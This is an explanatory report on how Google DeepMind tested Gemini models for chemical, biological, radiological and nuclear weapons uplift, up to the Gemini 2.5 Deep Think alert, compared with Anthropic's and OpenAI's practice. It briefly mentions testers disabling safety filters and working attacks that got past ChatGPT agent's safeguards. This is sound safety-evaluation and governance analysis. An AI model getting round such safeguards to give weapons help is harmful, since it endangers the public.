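# Google DeepMind's assessments of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk in Gemini models, and the Gemini 2.5 Deep Think alert

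## How Google's framework defines dangerous help with weapons

Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, builds the Gemini family of models and tests the strongest ones for how much they could help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. On 1 August 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that pursues several lines of reasoning in parallel. In the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), which describes the model and its tests, Google DeepMind announced that Deep Think had reached an early-warning threshold for such help. It could not yet say whether the model had also reached the more serious critical level beyond that threshold. In November 2025 Google reported that the critical level had not been reached. In October 2026 it stated that a later model, Gemini 4 Argon, may have reached the corresponding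 level for biology.

These verdicts all depend on the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), the company's published rules for testing its strongest models for severe risks and responding to the results. Google DeepMind was the third frontier AI company to adopt such a framework, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, and has revised it three times since May 2024. Version 2.0, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (4 February 2025), was in force when Deep Think came out. It has one level for weapons, CBRN Uplift Level 1, which a model reaches if it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and thereby cause a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event".

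Chemical weapons poison people, biological weapons infect them or use toxins from living things, radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and nuclear weapons cause one. A language model can supply knowledge about these weapons but not materials, so Google DeepMind describes the domain as one of "information risks". In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out the company's safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) judged biological assistance the most worrying, because biology seems to favour the attacker over the defender, contagion can multiply the harm, and the barrier to entry is relatively low. They also acknowledged significant uncertainty about how much biological risk AI adds.

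### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model, compared with what they could do without it. A statement about uplift therefore means little unless this baseline is specified.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured uplift. In an invented example, an amateur has a 1 per cent chance of completing some stage of an attack with books and search engines, 3 per cent with existing chatbots, and 4 per cent with a new model. The new model quadruples the chance compared with books and search engines, but raises it by only a third compared with existing chatbots. A company that always compared each new model with existing chatbots could release a long series of models, each slightly more helpful than the last, without ever recording a large uplift.

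*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring the increase in risk in absolute rather than relative terms, since a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. It leaves open whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether to count the company's own systems or only those of its competitors.

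Google DeepMind compares the help a model gives with CBRN weapons to "a counterfactual of not using generative AI systems", according to a footnote to the version 2 definition. This baseline does not rise as chatbots improve, so it is stricter than a comparison with last year's models. In the same document, the company used a different baseline for one of its cyberattack levels, the AI technology and tooling of 2024. However, it reserved the right to adjust its recommended security levels if a model's abilities do not differ meaningfully from those of widely available models that have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks.

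The Deep Think card repeats the footnote, but the experts Google DeepMind asked to estimate the model's uplift compared it with web searches. The two baselines are similar, since a person without generative AI would do much of the work through a search engine. But that person also has textbooks, journals and colleagues, so a comparison with web search alone could overstate uplift as defined. Search engines had also begun to show AI-written summaries by 2025, and Google DeepMind did not specify whether its experts counted those as part of searching. If they did, the comparison would understate uplift.

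*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes knowledge-based uplift, which improves written plans and protocols, from "real uplift", which improves performance in the laboratory. Studies of biological risk have mostly measured knowledge-based uplift, although an attack requires real uplift.

### From threat model to safety case

The FSF's procedure for applying these ideas starts with a threat model, a detailed account of who might attack, how, and through which steps. Shah and colleagues say the aim is to describe realistically the most plausible routes to harm and the damage to expect from each. For CBRN weapons, Google DeepMind's specialists and outside partners looked in particular for bottlenecks, the difficult steps an attack needs to succeed. Help with an easy step changes little, because the attacker would have managed it anyway. The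 company has kept its threat models secret to prevent misuse.

Google DeepMind uses the threat models to derive a critical capability level (CCL), the minimum capability at which a model may, without safeguards, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company calls its levels conservative and admits that it does not know how far they would translate into real-world harm. A model can therefore reach a CCL and need strong safeguards without Google expecting it to cause a catastrophe.

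Nobody can test for the level directly, since that would mean watching an amateur try to build a weapon. Google DeepMind relies on proxies, which it calls early warning evaluations. Shah and colleagues list several forms these can take:

- multiple-choice questions, for instance on how to synthesise a pathogen;
- open questions whose answers a human scores;
- tasks that the model carries out as an agent, using tools;
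- trials in which people attempt a hard task with the model's help.

Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability, because safeguards can hide a skill without removing it, and someone who stole the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) could disable the safeguards. Google DeepMind ran its capability tests on Deep Think without the safeguards it later deployed.

The company then sets an alert threshold, a result on these evaluations that signals that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. It lies below the critical level, and the gap between them is the safety buffer:

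```
less able              safety buffer                 more able
-----------------|=======================|------------------->
          alert threshold    critical capability level
```

The buffer is needed because development continues between tests. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines model size, data, algorithmic progress and computing power, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Suppose, for illustration, that the critical level is 10 units of effective compute. If the alert threshold were also 10, a test at 9 units would not trigger an alert, and the next test would come at 54, well past the critical level. To prevent this, the alert threshold must be no higher than 10 divided by 6, or about 1.7 units. A test at 1.5 units would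 then not trigger an alert, but the next test, at 9 units, would do so before the model reached the critical level.

Version 2 dropped these intervals. Google DeepMind promised to test "regularly", and to test more often or move the threshold if models improved faster than the buffer allowed for. It didn't specify the size of the buffer or what score counts as an alert for CBRN weapons. Even so, having a buffer puts the framework ahead of some others. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers often leave out the safety margins that regulatory guidance calls for. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which they cite, the margin should allow for tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability and safeguards that users get around, as well as the passage of time.

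A model that triggers an alert may be well short of the critical level or just under it. It may also have passed that level, if the tests missed something or if its ability jumped across the whole buffer between two rounds of testing. Google DeepMind could therefore report in the same document that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold and that the company "cannot rule out" the critical level.

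Once a model triggers an alert, Google DeepMind studies how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, consulting outside experts where it sees a need. The plan can range from extra testing to a halt. The wording on halts softened between versions of the framework. In 2024 the company wrote that if safeguards were not ready, it "would" either put deployment or development on hold or add protocols to keep the model from reaching a critical level, or being released at one, without protection. In 2025 it wrote that a response plan "may" involve a hold, and added that its adherence to the framework may depend on whether other companies adopt similar rules.

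If a model reaches a critical level, version 2 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level. A corporate governance body must find the case adequate before general release, and the company must keep it up to date afterwards. The model's weights also need protection against theft. For CBRN Uplift Level 1, the protection required is roughly the second security level on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Google DeepMind reasoned that a leak could be highly damaging but that low-resourced actors are unlikely to be able to steal the weights.

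An alert alone requires a response plan, not a safety case. Google DeepMind nevertheless prepared a safety case for Deep Think, which its internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before launch. It has not been published. Version 2 of the framework does not require the company to show safety cases to outsiders. It includes only an aim to share information with governments when a model at a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety.

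### The definition, word by word

CBRN Uplift Level 1 replaced two earlier levels that covered only biology. In 2024 Google DeepMind listed chemical, radiological and nuclear risks only as possible additions, though it was already testing for them.

| | Version 1, amateur level | Version 1, expert level | Version 2, CBRN Uplift Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | A non-expert | An expert, with a PhD or more | A low-resourced actor |
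| Weapons | Known biological threats | Novel biological threats | All four CBRN classes |
| Help | Significantly enables development | Significantly enables development | Significant assistance with dual-use scientific protocols |
| Harm | Severe harm | An incident of high severity | A mass casualty event |
| Baseline | "Other means" | None given | No generative AI |

The new level covered more weapons but fewer attackers. In 2024, Google DeepMind justified the expert level by noting that very few biological agents could do exceptional harm, and that discovering another, or a way to enhance one, would make a very severe attack or accident more likely. Version 2 dropped the expert level. In its footnotes, the company explains why it removed a separate category for autonomous AI and reorganised its deployment safeguards, but gives no reason for this change. In August 2025, helping a well-funded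 virologist design a new biological agent would not by itself have been enough for a model to meet the new level's definition.

"Low-resourced actor" is the least clear phrase. Google DeepMind did not say whether such a person lacks money, equipment, training, or some mixture. The earlier term, "non-expert", at least referred to knowledge. An unemployed microbiologist working in a rented room has few resources but is still an expert, and a model might help that person a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which shortage matters.

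A scientific protocol is a written procedure for laboratory work, and it is dual-use if it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. This part of the definition is easier to meet than "instructions for a weapon" would be, because a model can meet it by helping with techniques that ordinary researchers use every day. That also makes safeguards difficult to design, since a filter that blocks an attacker may block a researcher too.

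The assistance must also substantially increase the actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event, so a model that explains a procedure well but leaves the attacker stuck at a later bottleneck may not meet the definition. Google DeepMind gives a self-replicating agent as its example of such an event, which in practice suggests a biological weapon.

The framework does not quantify "significantly", "low-resourced", "substantial" or "mass casualty". Version 2 is more exact about other risks. Its level for assistance with cyberattacks requires costs to fall by an order of magnitude or more, and its level for speeding up AI research gives a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. Shah and colleagues, writing two months after version 2, acknowledged that testing whether a model "meaningfully" increases an amateur's ability to do severe harm requires first quantifying that word and deciding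 which weapons count, which takes an enormous amount of threat modelling. Ziosi and colleagues caution that scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. But without numbers, the verdict on a borderline model depends on expert judgement, which outsiders cannot repeat without seeing the threat models.

Google DeepMind kept this wording for less than eight months. It redefined the level in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 22 September 2025. In April 2026 it added a lower tier of "tracked capability levels" for significant rather than severe harm.

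### What other companies had agreed

Other companies' thresholds were vague too. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, compared its members' thresholds for biological risk. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus that companies should look harder at a model once it provides "non-expert uplift", meaning that it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The forum admitted that "significant" was ambiguous and left developers to use their own judgement.

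The companies shared this idea but used different baselines. OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with other publicly available research and tools. The forum observed that a fixed year keeps the baseline from shifting as AI improves but may become too rigid as the wider risk changes, and it called the right choice an open question. The companies also described the attacker in different levels of detail. Anthropic specified a basic background in science or engineering, funding and up to a year of work, while Google DeepMind specified only "low-resourced". Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each had a further threshold for help to experts or state programmes, but the forum listed only one threshold for Google DeepMind.

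The forum cautioned that an attacker with the right information may still lack the necessary laboratory and dangerous materials. It therefore recommended using such a threshold mainly to decide when a model needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. It also advised against basing that decision on any single test, and acknowledged that nobody yet knew which combination of evidence would be enough.

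## December 2023 to July 2025: low-risk verdicts from Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google tested the first Gemini models for CBRN risks before it had published any rule for judging the results. It continued to judge the risk low up to the summer of 2025, but its reasoning changed. At first, it judged that its models were unlikely to give out information that could lead to catastrophe. By Gemini 2.5 Pro, it said the model gave accurate, detailed technical help that might lower some barriers for an attacker, but argued that this still fell short of the critical level.

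### Gemini 1.0: expert grades without a threshold

*Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on the first generation of models, has one row on CBRN risks in a table of "dangerous capabilities". The report dates from December 2023, but the results described here come from a later revision, which also covers Gemini Advanced, a chatbot built on the largest model, Ultra.

Google asked the models 50 adversarial questions in each of three domains: biological, radiological and nuclear. Specialists graded the answers against a set of questions, such as how accurate an answer was and how far a non-expert could act on it. Google also tested the models' knowledge of these domains with multiple-choice questions. For chemistry, it relied on more than 360 closed questions about chemical hazards, with no human graders. It concluded that the models were "unlikely to provide CBRN information that would lead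 to catastrophic harm".

The question counts are the only CBRN numbers in the report. Google didn't publish any scores or say how many experts took part, how they rated the answers, or what rating would have changed the verdict. It called the tests an early warning system but didn't define the level of danger they were meant to warn of.

The chemistry test was particularly weak evidence about the risk. A model could score highly by knowing which substances are toxic or explosive, as a laboratory safety officer must, and still not be much use to someone trying to produce or spread a chemical weapon.

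The word "provide" is also a problem, because refusals could have made the models look less knowledgeable than they were. Google ran its safety evaluations on models that had already gone through safety training, and Gemini Advanced also had filters. Google did not report how many of the 150 questions the models had refused.

Independent groups also tested a December 2023 version of Ultra for CBRN and other risks over several weeks. They designed their own tests and wrote their own reports. Google wanted them to do most of the testing with the safety filters on, so that the results would reflect what users would encounter. It did not name the groups in its report or include their CBRN findings.

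### From Gemini 1.5 to Gemini 2.0

Alongside the table, Google promised more detail in an upcoming paper. In March 2024 Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues published *Evaluating frontier models for dangerous capabilities*, which covers four areas: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (an AI system acquiring resources and spreading on its own) and self-reasoning. It does not cover CBRN weapons. In later documents, Google cites the paper for its cybersecurity tests.

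Two months later, the first version of the FSF introduced two biology levels as formal thresholds. CBRN Uplift Level 1 followed in February 2025. Google had released Gemini 1.5 Pro before introducing any of these levels. It described its programme of outside testing in the 2024 Gemini 1.5 technical report, and in 2025 it compared the model retrospectively with later ones. This qualitative assessment found that CBRN-related ability had risen from 1.5 Pro through 2.0 to 2.5 Pro, but that no Gemini model could yet take an attacker reliably through the key bottleneck stages. By that assessment, 1.5 Pro was below a critical level that Google set after the model's release.

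The documents on Gemini 2.0 add less. Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025), dated 15 April, leaves dangerous-capability results to separate reports, which the company said it would publish at regular intervals. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists cards for 2.0 Flash and the smaller 2.0 Flash-Lite but not for 2.0 Pro, which the company used as the main comparison for 2.5 Pro. Public information about 2.0's CBRN abilities came mainly from the company's remarks about Gemini 2.5. In spring 2025, it wrote that its tests of the 2.0 generation had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level.

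### Gemini 2.5 Pro: more knowledge, same verdict

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model for which Google reported CBRN results against CBRN Uplift Level 1. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, defines the level, answers "No" to whether the model had reached it, and explains Google's methods. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which Google's Gemini Team first issued on 17 June, repeats that verdict word for word and adds the findings of outside testers.

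| | Biological | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0, Google's tests | 50 open questions with expert grading; multiple choice | More than 360 closed questions on hazards | 50 open questions per domain with expert grading; multiple choice |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's tests | Open questions with expert assessment; multiple choice | Multiple choice | Open questions with expert assessment |
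| Gemini 2.5 Pro, outside testers | Experts role-playing attackers and drawing up a plan | Same exercise as for biology | Broad single questions, then follow-up on high-risk topics |

Google used three outside sets of multiple-choice questions, which cover virology, laboratory methods in biology, and hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry. It ran each set 100 times with the answer options shuffled and charted the average scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the best earlier Gemini model on all three sets, and the differences were statistically significant.

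Google reasoned that a model that cannot answer the multiple-choice questions is less likely to be able to cause severe harm, because an attacker needs this kind of knowledge, though it is not enough for an attack. A high score therefore did not show that a model was dangerous. But as each generation scored higher, the multiple-choice tests gave less support to a low-risk verdict, which came to depend more on the open-ended questions.

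Each open-ended question dealt with one short step in a longer route to an attack. Google varied the type of attacker, the equipment and the intended harm. Some were questions a non-expert might ask, while others would challenge someone with a PhD and many years of experience. Domain experts led the assessment of whether answers were accurate, complete and actionable. 2.5 Pro often gave more detailed and accurate answers than earlier models did to the same prompts, and in some areas the experts found its answers more technically precise and potentially actionable. But the model did not help consistently or completely with all the key bottleneck steps.

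Google did not ask 2.5 Pro open-ended questions about chemistry, so its internal evidence on chemical weapons consisted of multiple-choice results, even though the level it was assessing covers chemical weapons as much as biological ones. Google said its outside testers did assess chemistry.

Those testers worked on a preview version of the model dated 6 May. For chemistry and biology, an outside group had specialists in fields including logistics play attackers with a defined mission. They questioned the model for help in drawing up a plan within set limits on time and resources, and the plan was then graded for scientific and logistical feasibility. This is closer to the threat models behind the FSF than a set of separate questions is, since a plan can fail on transport or timing even when the science is right. The group found the model's information detailed in some scenarios and often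 accurate, but judged the steps too general to enable an attacker.

Another group tested radiological and nuclear risks. It began with single questions across the whole chain of steps, then pursued the high-risk topics over several turns. It also examined the summaries of the model's reasoning, which can contain details missing from the final answer. It found the responses accurate but not detailed enough to act on. This group did not measure uplift, which is how much better an attacker would do with the model's answers.

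The outside testers' findings are more reassuring than those of Google's experts, who had seen some potentially actionable answers. Both could be right, because the two groups used different questions and tested different versions of the model. The outside testers used a publicly available version and could turn its safety filters down or off. The documents do not contain enough detail to show which of these differences matters most.

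### What the verdict conceded

Google answered "No" on whether 2.5 Pro had reached the critical level because the model did not yet "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". But Google also wrote that the model's technical abilities were "potentially lowering barriers across multiple operational stages" of certain routes to harm, specifically for low-resourced actors. By gathering and supplementing scattered procedures, the model gave "incremental uplift" over what an open-source search could readily supply.

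That reason seems to set a stricter standard than the definition does. CBRN Uplift Level 1 requires a substantial increase in an attacker's ability, not help with every hard step. In an attack with five independent bottleneck steps, an amateur with a 20 per cent chance of getting through each would have about a 0.03 per cent chance of completing all five. If a model raised the odds to 60 per cent at four of the steps and left the fifth unchanged, the overall chance would rise to about 2.6 per cent, 81 times as high. These figures are made up, but they illustrate how help with only some steps can greatly increase the chance of success.

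This argument doesn't hold if the amateur cannot manage the fifth step even with the model's help. The chance of success is then zero, however much the model helps with the other four. Google may have had such steps in mind. Whether its verdict was sound therefore depends on what the bottlenecks are and how firmly they block an amateur, and that information is in the unpublished threat models.

Google also noted that many of the concepts in 2.5 Pro's answers were already accessible by prompting Gemini 2.0. This is relevant to how much risk releasing the new model would add, but not to whether it had reached the level, because the FSF measures uplift against a baseline that excludes all generative AI.

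Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the CBRN alert threshold either, although it had triggered an alert for cyberattacks. Google sets its alert thresholds "significantly below" the critical levels. So by its account, a model could give potentially actionable answers and lower barriers at several stages of an attack and still be below the point where closer study begins. That may be reasonable, but Google did not publish the threshold, so readers could not tell how far below it the model was.

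The threshold also determined which versions Google tested. When Google updated the model in May, it did not repeat the CBRN tests, and the results table has "N/A" for the new version. Google instead inferred from the March version, which had not triggered an alert, that the update was unlikely to reach the critical level. The safety buffer is meant to allow this kind of inference.

### A release without a model card

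Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 with no information about safety testing, according to the timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. The AI newsletter Transformer called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and noted that Google's announcement did not mention safety. In early April, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company had not published a model card because it considered the release "experimental".

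In the Fortune article *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) compared this with Google's earlier promises. At the White House in July 2023, the company had agreed to publish reports on major new models, including dangerous-capability tests as far as it could responsibly disclose them. It had signed up to a similar G7 code of conduct that October. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, it had promised transparency about its risk assessments and the role of governments and other outsiders in them. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had carried out "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release and that documentation was forthcoming. The spokesperson did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

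The first version of the card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and contains no CBRN result. Google listed FSF evaluations among the testing it had done and said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the documentation "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests before the release, and perhaps still had not, but said it might instead be holding the results back until the model left its preview stage. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

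The published record doesn't show which of Bankston's explanations was right, and it is also consistent with another. In the May version of the card, Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence about Gemini 2.5. Under the FSF's logic, if 2.0 had stayed below the alert threshold, Google could have released 2.5 Pro based on those earlier results and run the new CBRN tests later. This would depend on ability rising fairly smoothly from one model to the next. In June, Google said it had run the full set of tests because of "marked improvements across the board" from 2.0 Pro to 2.5 Pro. It did not date the CBRN tests in either document, and the spokesperson's April statement did not mention FSF evaluations.

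The outside CBRN tests probably came too late to affect the March decision. The outside groups tested a version dated six weeks after the first release, not the final version that became generally available in June. Google explained that it had wanted early findings.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's CBRN results were public sooner than some critics later implied. PauseAI records that Google updated the model card on 28 April to mention "third party external testers", a phrase that appears in the CBRN section of the 9 May version. The full section was therefore public by 9 May, 45 days after the model's release, and perhaps by 28 April. The June report, published 12 weeks after release, added the external findings.

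In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (29 August 2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". TIME reported that they included the former defence secretary Des Browne. They argued that a model counts as deployed once anyone on the internet can use it, whatever label the company gives it. They asked Google to adopt that definition, commit to a timeline for publishing safety reports, and identify which government agencies and other outsiders were involved in testing each model and when they did it.

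Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was meeting its public commitments, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025). Its spokesperson added that the UK AI Security Institute and other third parties check its models, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". This partly answered a question Fortune had first asked in April. The spokesperson did not say when the institute had tested the model, which version it had used or whether it had looked at CBRN risks.

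The critics' complaint about timing fits the spirit of the commitments better than the letter. The Seoul passages they quote set no deadline for publication, and PauseAI itself accused Google of violating only the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment. But a safety report is most useful when people are deciding whether and how to use a model, and the public had access to 2.5 Pro for at least a month without any CBRN findings. The complaint about governments is stronger. Google had promised to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in its risk assessments, but in its June report it described its outside testers only as including "civil society and commercial organizations", without disclosing that the British institute was involved.

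### What a reader could check

The Gemini 2.5 Pro documents at least let readers see the level Google was judging the model against and follow its argument that the model had not reached it. Readers could do neither for Gemini 1.0. Researchers who had the multiple-choice questions could also test the public version of 2.5 Pro on them, although its safeguards might make it refuse some questions, which would lower its score.

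The results on the open-ended questions, which mostly determined the verdict, were much harder to check. Google had disclosed the number of questions per domain for Gemini 1.0, but not for 2.5 Pro. It also published no grades for 2.5 Pro and did not say how often its experts agreed or how many answers helped at a bottleneck. It reported no test in which people attempted the same tasks with only a search engine, so its finding of only "incremental" uplift over search was an expert opinion.

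Some of this secrecy is justified. The prompts and the best answers could help an attacker, and the Seoul commitments exempt disclosures that would increase risk. But publishing the number of questions, or the rate at which experts disagreed, seems unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

The outside tests made the verdict somewhat less dependent on Google's word, because the outside groups chose their own methods. But Google paid them, did not name them and summarised their CBRN findings in a few sentences. Google's own specialists then rated the severity of the outputs the groups had collected and decided whether any crossed a critical level.

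Google also wrote in the June report that models developed before its next regular round of tests were unlikely to reach a critical level for CBRN, among other risks. It released Deep Think 45 days later with a CBRN alert, and said it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level.

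## August 2025: what Google announced about Deep Think

Besides its regular testing, Google DeepMind evaluates any model that could show an exceptional increase in capability. It ran the full set of tests on Deep Think because of "exceptional differences" from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models it had already assessed.

### The model and its launch

According to Google's launch announcement, *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025), Deep Think generates many ideas at once, compares them, and revises or combines them before answering. Google gave the model more time to reason and used new reinforcement learning techniques, which reward a model for good results during training, to encourage it to use that extra time.

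At launch, only Google AI Ultra subscribers could use Deep Think, and only for a fixed number of prompts a day. The software developer Willison (2025) noted that day in *Deep Think in the Gemini app* that the subscription cost $250 a month. Google planned to let selected testers use the model through its API in the following weeks.

The app version of Deep Think was a faster version of a model that had just reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The gold-medal model takes hours to work on a hard problem, and Google shared it with only a small group of mathematicians and academics. Google did not report separate CBRN tests of that model, although more thinking time might also make it more capable in other sciences.

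Deep Think scored 34.8 per cent without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6 per cent. On the 2025 olympiad problems, Deep Think scored 60.7 per cent and 2.5 Pro 31.6 per cent. But Google DeepMind found the two models broadly similar on a set of machine-learning research tasks, and saw no substantial improvement in one of its two sets of hacking exercises. The company did not specify which differences it had counted as exceptional, or how large a difference must be to trigger a full evaluation.

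### What the verdict meant

Google DeepMind judged that Deep Think knew enough about some CBRN scenarios, and some stages of an attack, "to be considered at early alert threshold". Elsewhere in the model card, Google also called this threshold "early warning" and the "early warning alert threshold". In the results table, the entry for whether the model had reached the critical capability level CBRN Uplift Level 1 begins "More evaluation needed". In the section on safeguards, Google said it was taking precautions because it "cannot rule out" that Deep Think had reached that level.

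These statements are consistent because Deep Think's results were high enough to trigger closer study, which had not yet established whether the model had also reached the critical level. The phrase "cannot rule out" reflects that uncertainty and does not indicate how likely either outcome was.

Still, the open verdict on CBRN weapons was more worrying than an alert alone would have been, because Google was not willing to say that Deep Think was below the critical level, or even that it probably was. For help with cyberattacks, Deep Think had also reached the alert threshold, as 2.5 Pro had before it, but Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. On whether Deep Think could substantially speed up AI research, Google answered "Likely no".

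Google had placed the March version of 2.5 Pro below the CBRN alert threshold, yet by August it could not rule out that Deep Think had crossed the whole safety buffer. The model's abilities may have risen steeply, but some of the change may also reflect better testing. Google credited its "evolving evaluations process" with making it better at spotting significant uplift, and it put Deep Think through an additional expert exercise that weighed heavily in the verdict. Running the same exercise on 2.5 Pro would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Google did not report doing so.

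Some press coverage confused the alert threshold with the critical level. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that the model had "crossed a critical threshold" in some risk areas and might know enough to give people with few resources significant help in building weapons of mass destruction. That is close to the definition of the critical level. In August, Google had neither found that Deep Think met this level nor ruled it out. In November 2025, it reported that a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, had not reached the critical level. The same article also understated the alert, writing that Deep Think "may have reached" a threshold that Google said it had reached.

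### Google's qualifications

Google ran the capability tests without the safeguards it later deployed, so the alert describes what the underlying model could do rather than what an Ultra subscriber could get from the app.

Google DeepMind ran the tests on a preliminary version of Deep Think. The public version had a slightly different thinking prompt and a different configuration for handling longer outputs. Google DeepMind did not believe these differences meaningfully affected its assessment, but it published no comparison of the two versions. The app version could also run code and use Google Search automatically, and Google did not specify whether its CBRN testers had those tools. Search could matter for a task that involves collecting scattered technical information.

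Google cautioned that carrying out an attack is difficult and prone to failure. A model might provide the specialised knowledge and skills an attacker needs, but it cannot supply the restricted tools and materials. Google's caution is a good reason not to equate an alert with an imminent attack, but it does not establish whether the model gave substantial uplift.

Google also kept the details of its threat models secret to prevent misuse, as Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had done in May. Readers therefore could not tell which scenarios had triggered the alert, or whether Deep Think's remaining gaps in knowledge were at steps where they would stop an attacker.

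### How Anthropic and OpenAI handled similar uncertainty

Earlier in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a model without being sure whether it had reached the company's own threshold for weapons assistance. Both companies applied the safeguards meant for models that had reached the threshold.

| | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI: ChatGPT agent | Google: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|---|
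| Release | May 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 1 August 2025 |
| Conclusion | Could not rule out the need for stronger safeguards | No "definitive evidence" of High capability, but treated as High | Alert threshold reached; critical level undecided |
| Main safeguards against misuse | Real-time filters, monitoring, rewards for reporting weaknesses | Real-time filters, account bans, rewards for reporting weaknesses | Measures to block dangerous answers, monitoring, account bans |
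| Published comparison of people with and without the model | Two-day planning exercise | One-hour quizzes | None |
| Outside testers | Several named | Several named | Not named |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a set of safeguards designed for models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor on important tests, so Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed the standard. The company said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

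Anthropic's policy is more definite than Google's about what the company must do when it is uncertain whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic must apply the higher standard if a model reaches a threshold, and also if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is far enough below it. Under version 2 of Google's framework, an alert requires only a response plan, and Google decides what the plan contains.

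ASL-3 added separate language models that check prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful content. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also searched past usage for signs of misuse, paid outsiders who found ways around the safeguards, and protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which makes it harder to steal such a large file unnoticed.

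Anthropic also published much more of the evidence behind its decision. In one trial, it gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with basic internet resources scored an average of 25 per cent, and those who also had Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 per cent, an uplift of 2.53 times. Before giving the result, Anthropic stated that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would create significant additional risk.

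Opus 4 passed by that standard, but Anthropic considered the result too close to the threshold to rule out the need for ASL-3. The groups were small, which supports its caution. Each average had a margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points, so the uplift could have been anywhere from 1.3 times (with scores of 38 and 50 per cent) to more than six times (with scores of 12 and 76 per cent).

Other tests also gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 83 per cent on one long virology task, above the 80 per cent that Anthropic had set as evidence for needing ASL-3. But it beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. A reader could use these figures to argue either that Anthropic had been too cautious or that it should have declared the threshold crossed.

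OpenAI's decision concerned ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability was that a model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company lacked definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but treated it as High anyway. OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had already been on the verge of reaching the threshold, and that a series of minor improvements could carry a model over it. Comparing each new model only with the last one could miss such a change. OpenAI also treated its GPT-5 reasoning model as High on 7 August, six days after Google released Deep Think, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

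For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI switched on a two-stage filter covering all traffic. A fast classifier flags content about biology, and a reasoning model then determines whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI reported that the classifier caught 96 per cent of biology-related content, and that the reasoning model caught about 84 per cent of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult test set. OpenAI also disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had found seven attacks that worked broadly against early versions of the product, and that it had patched all seven.

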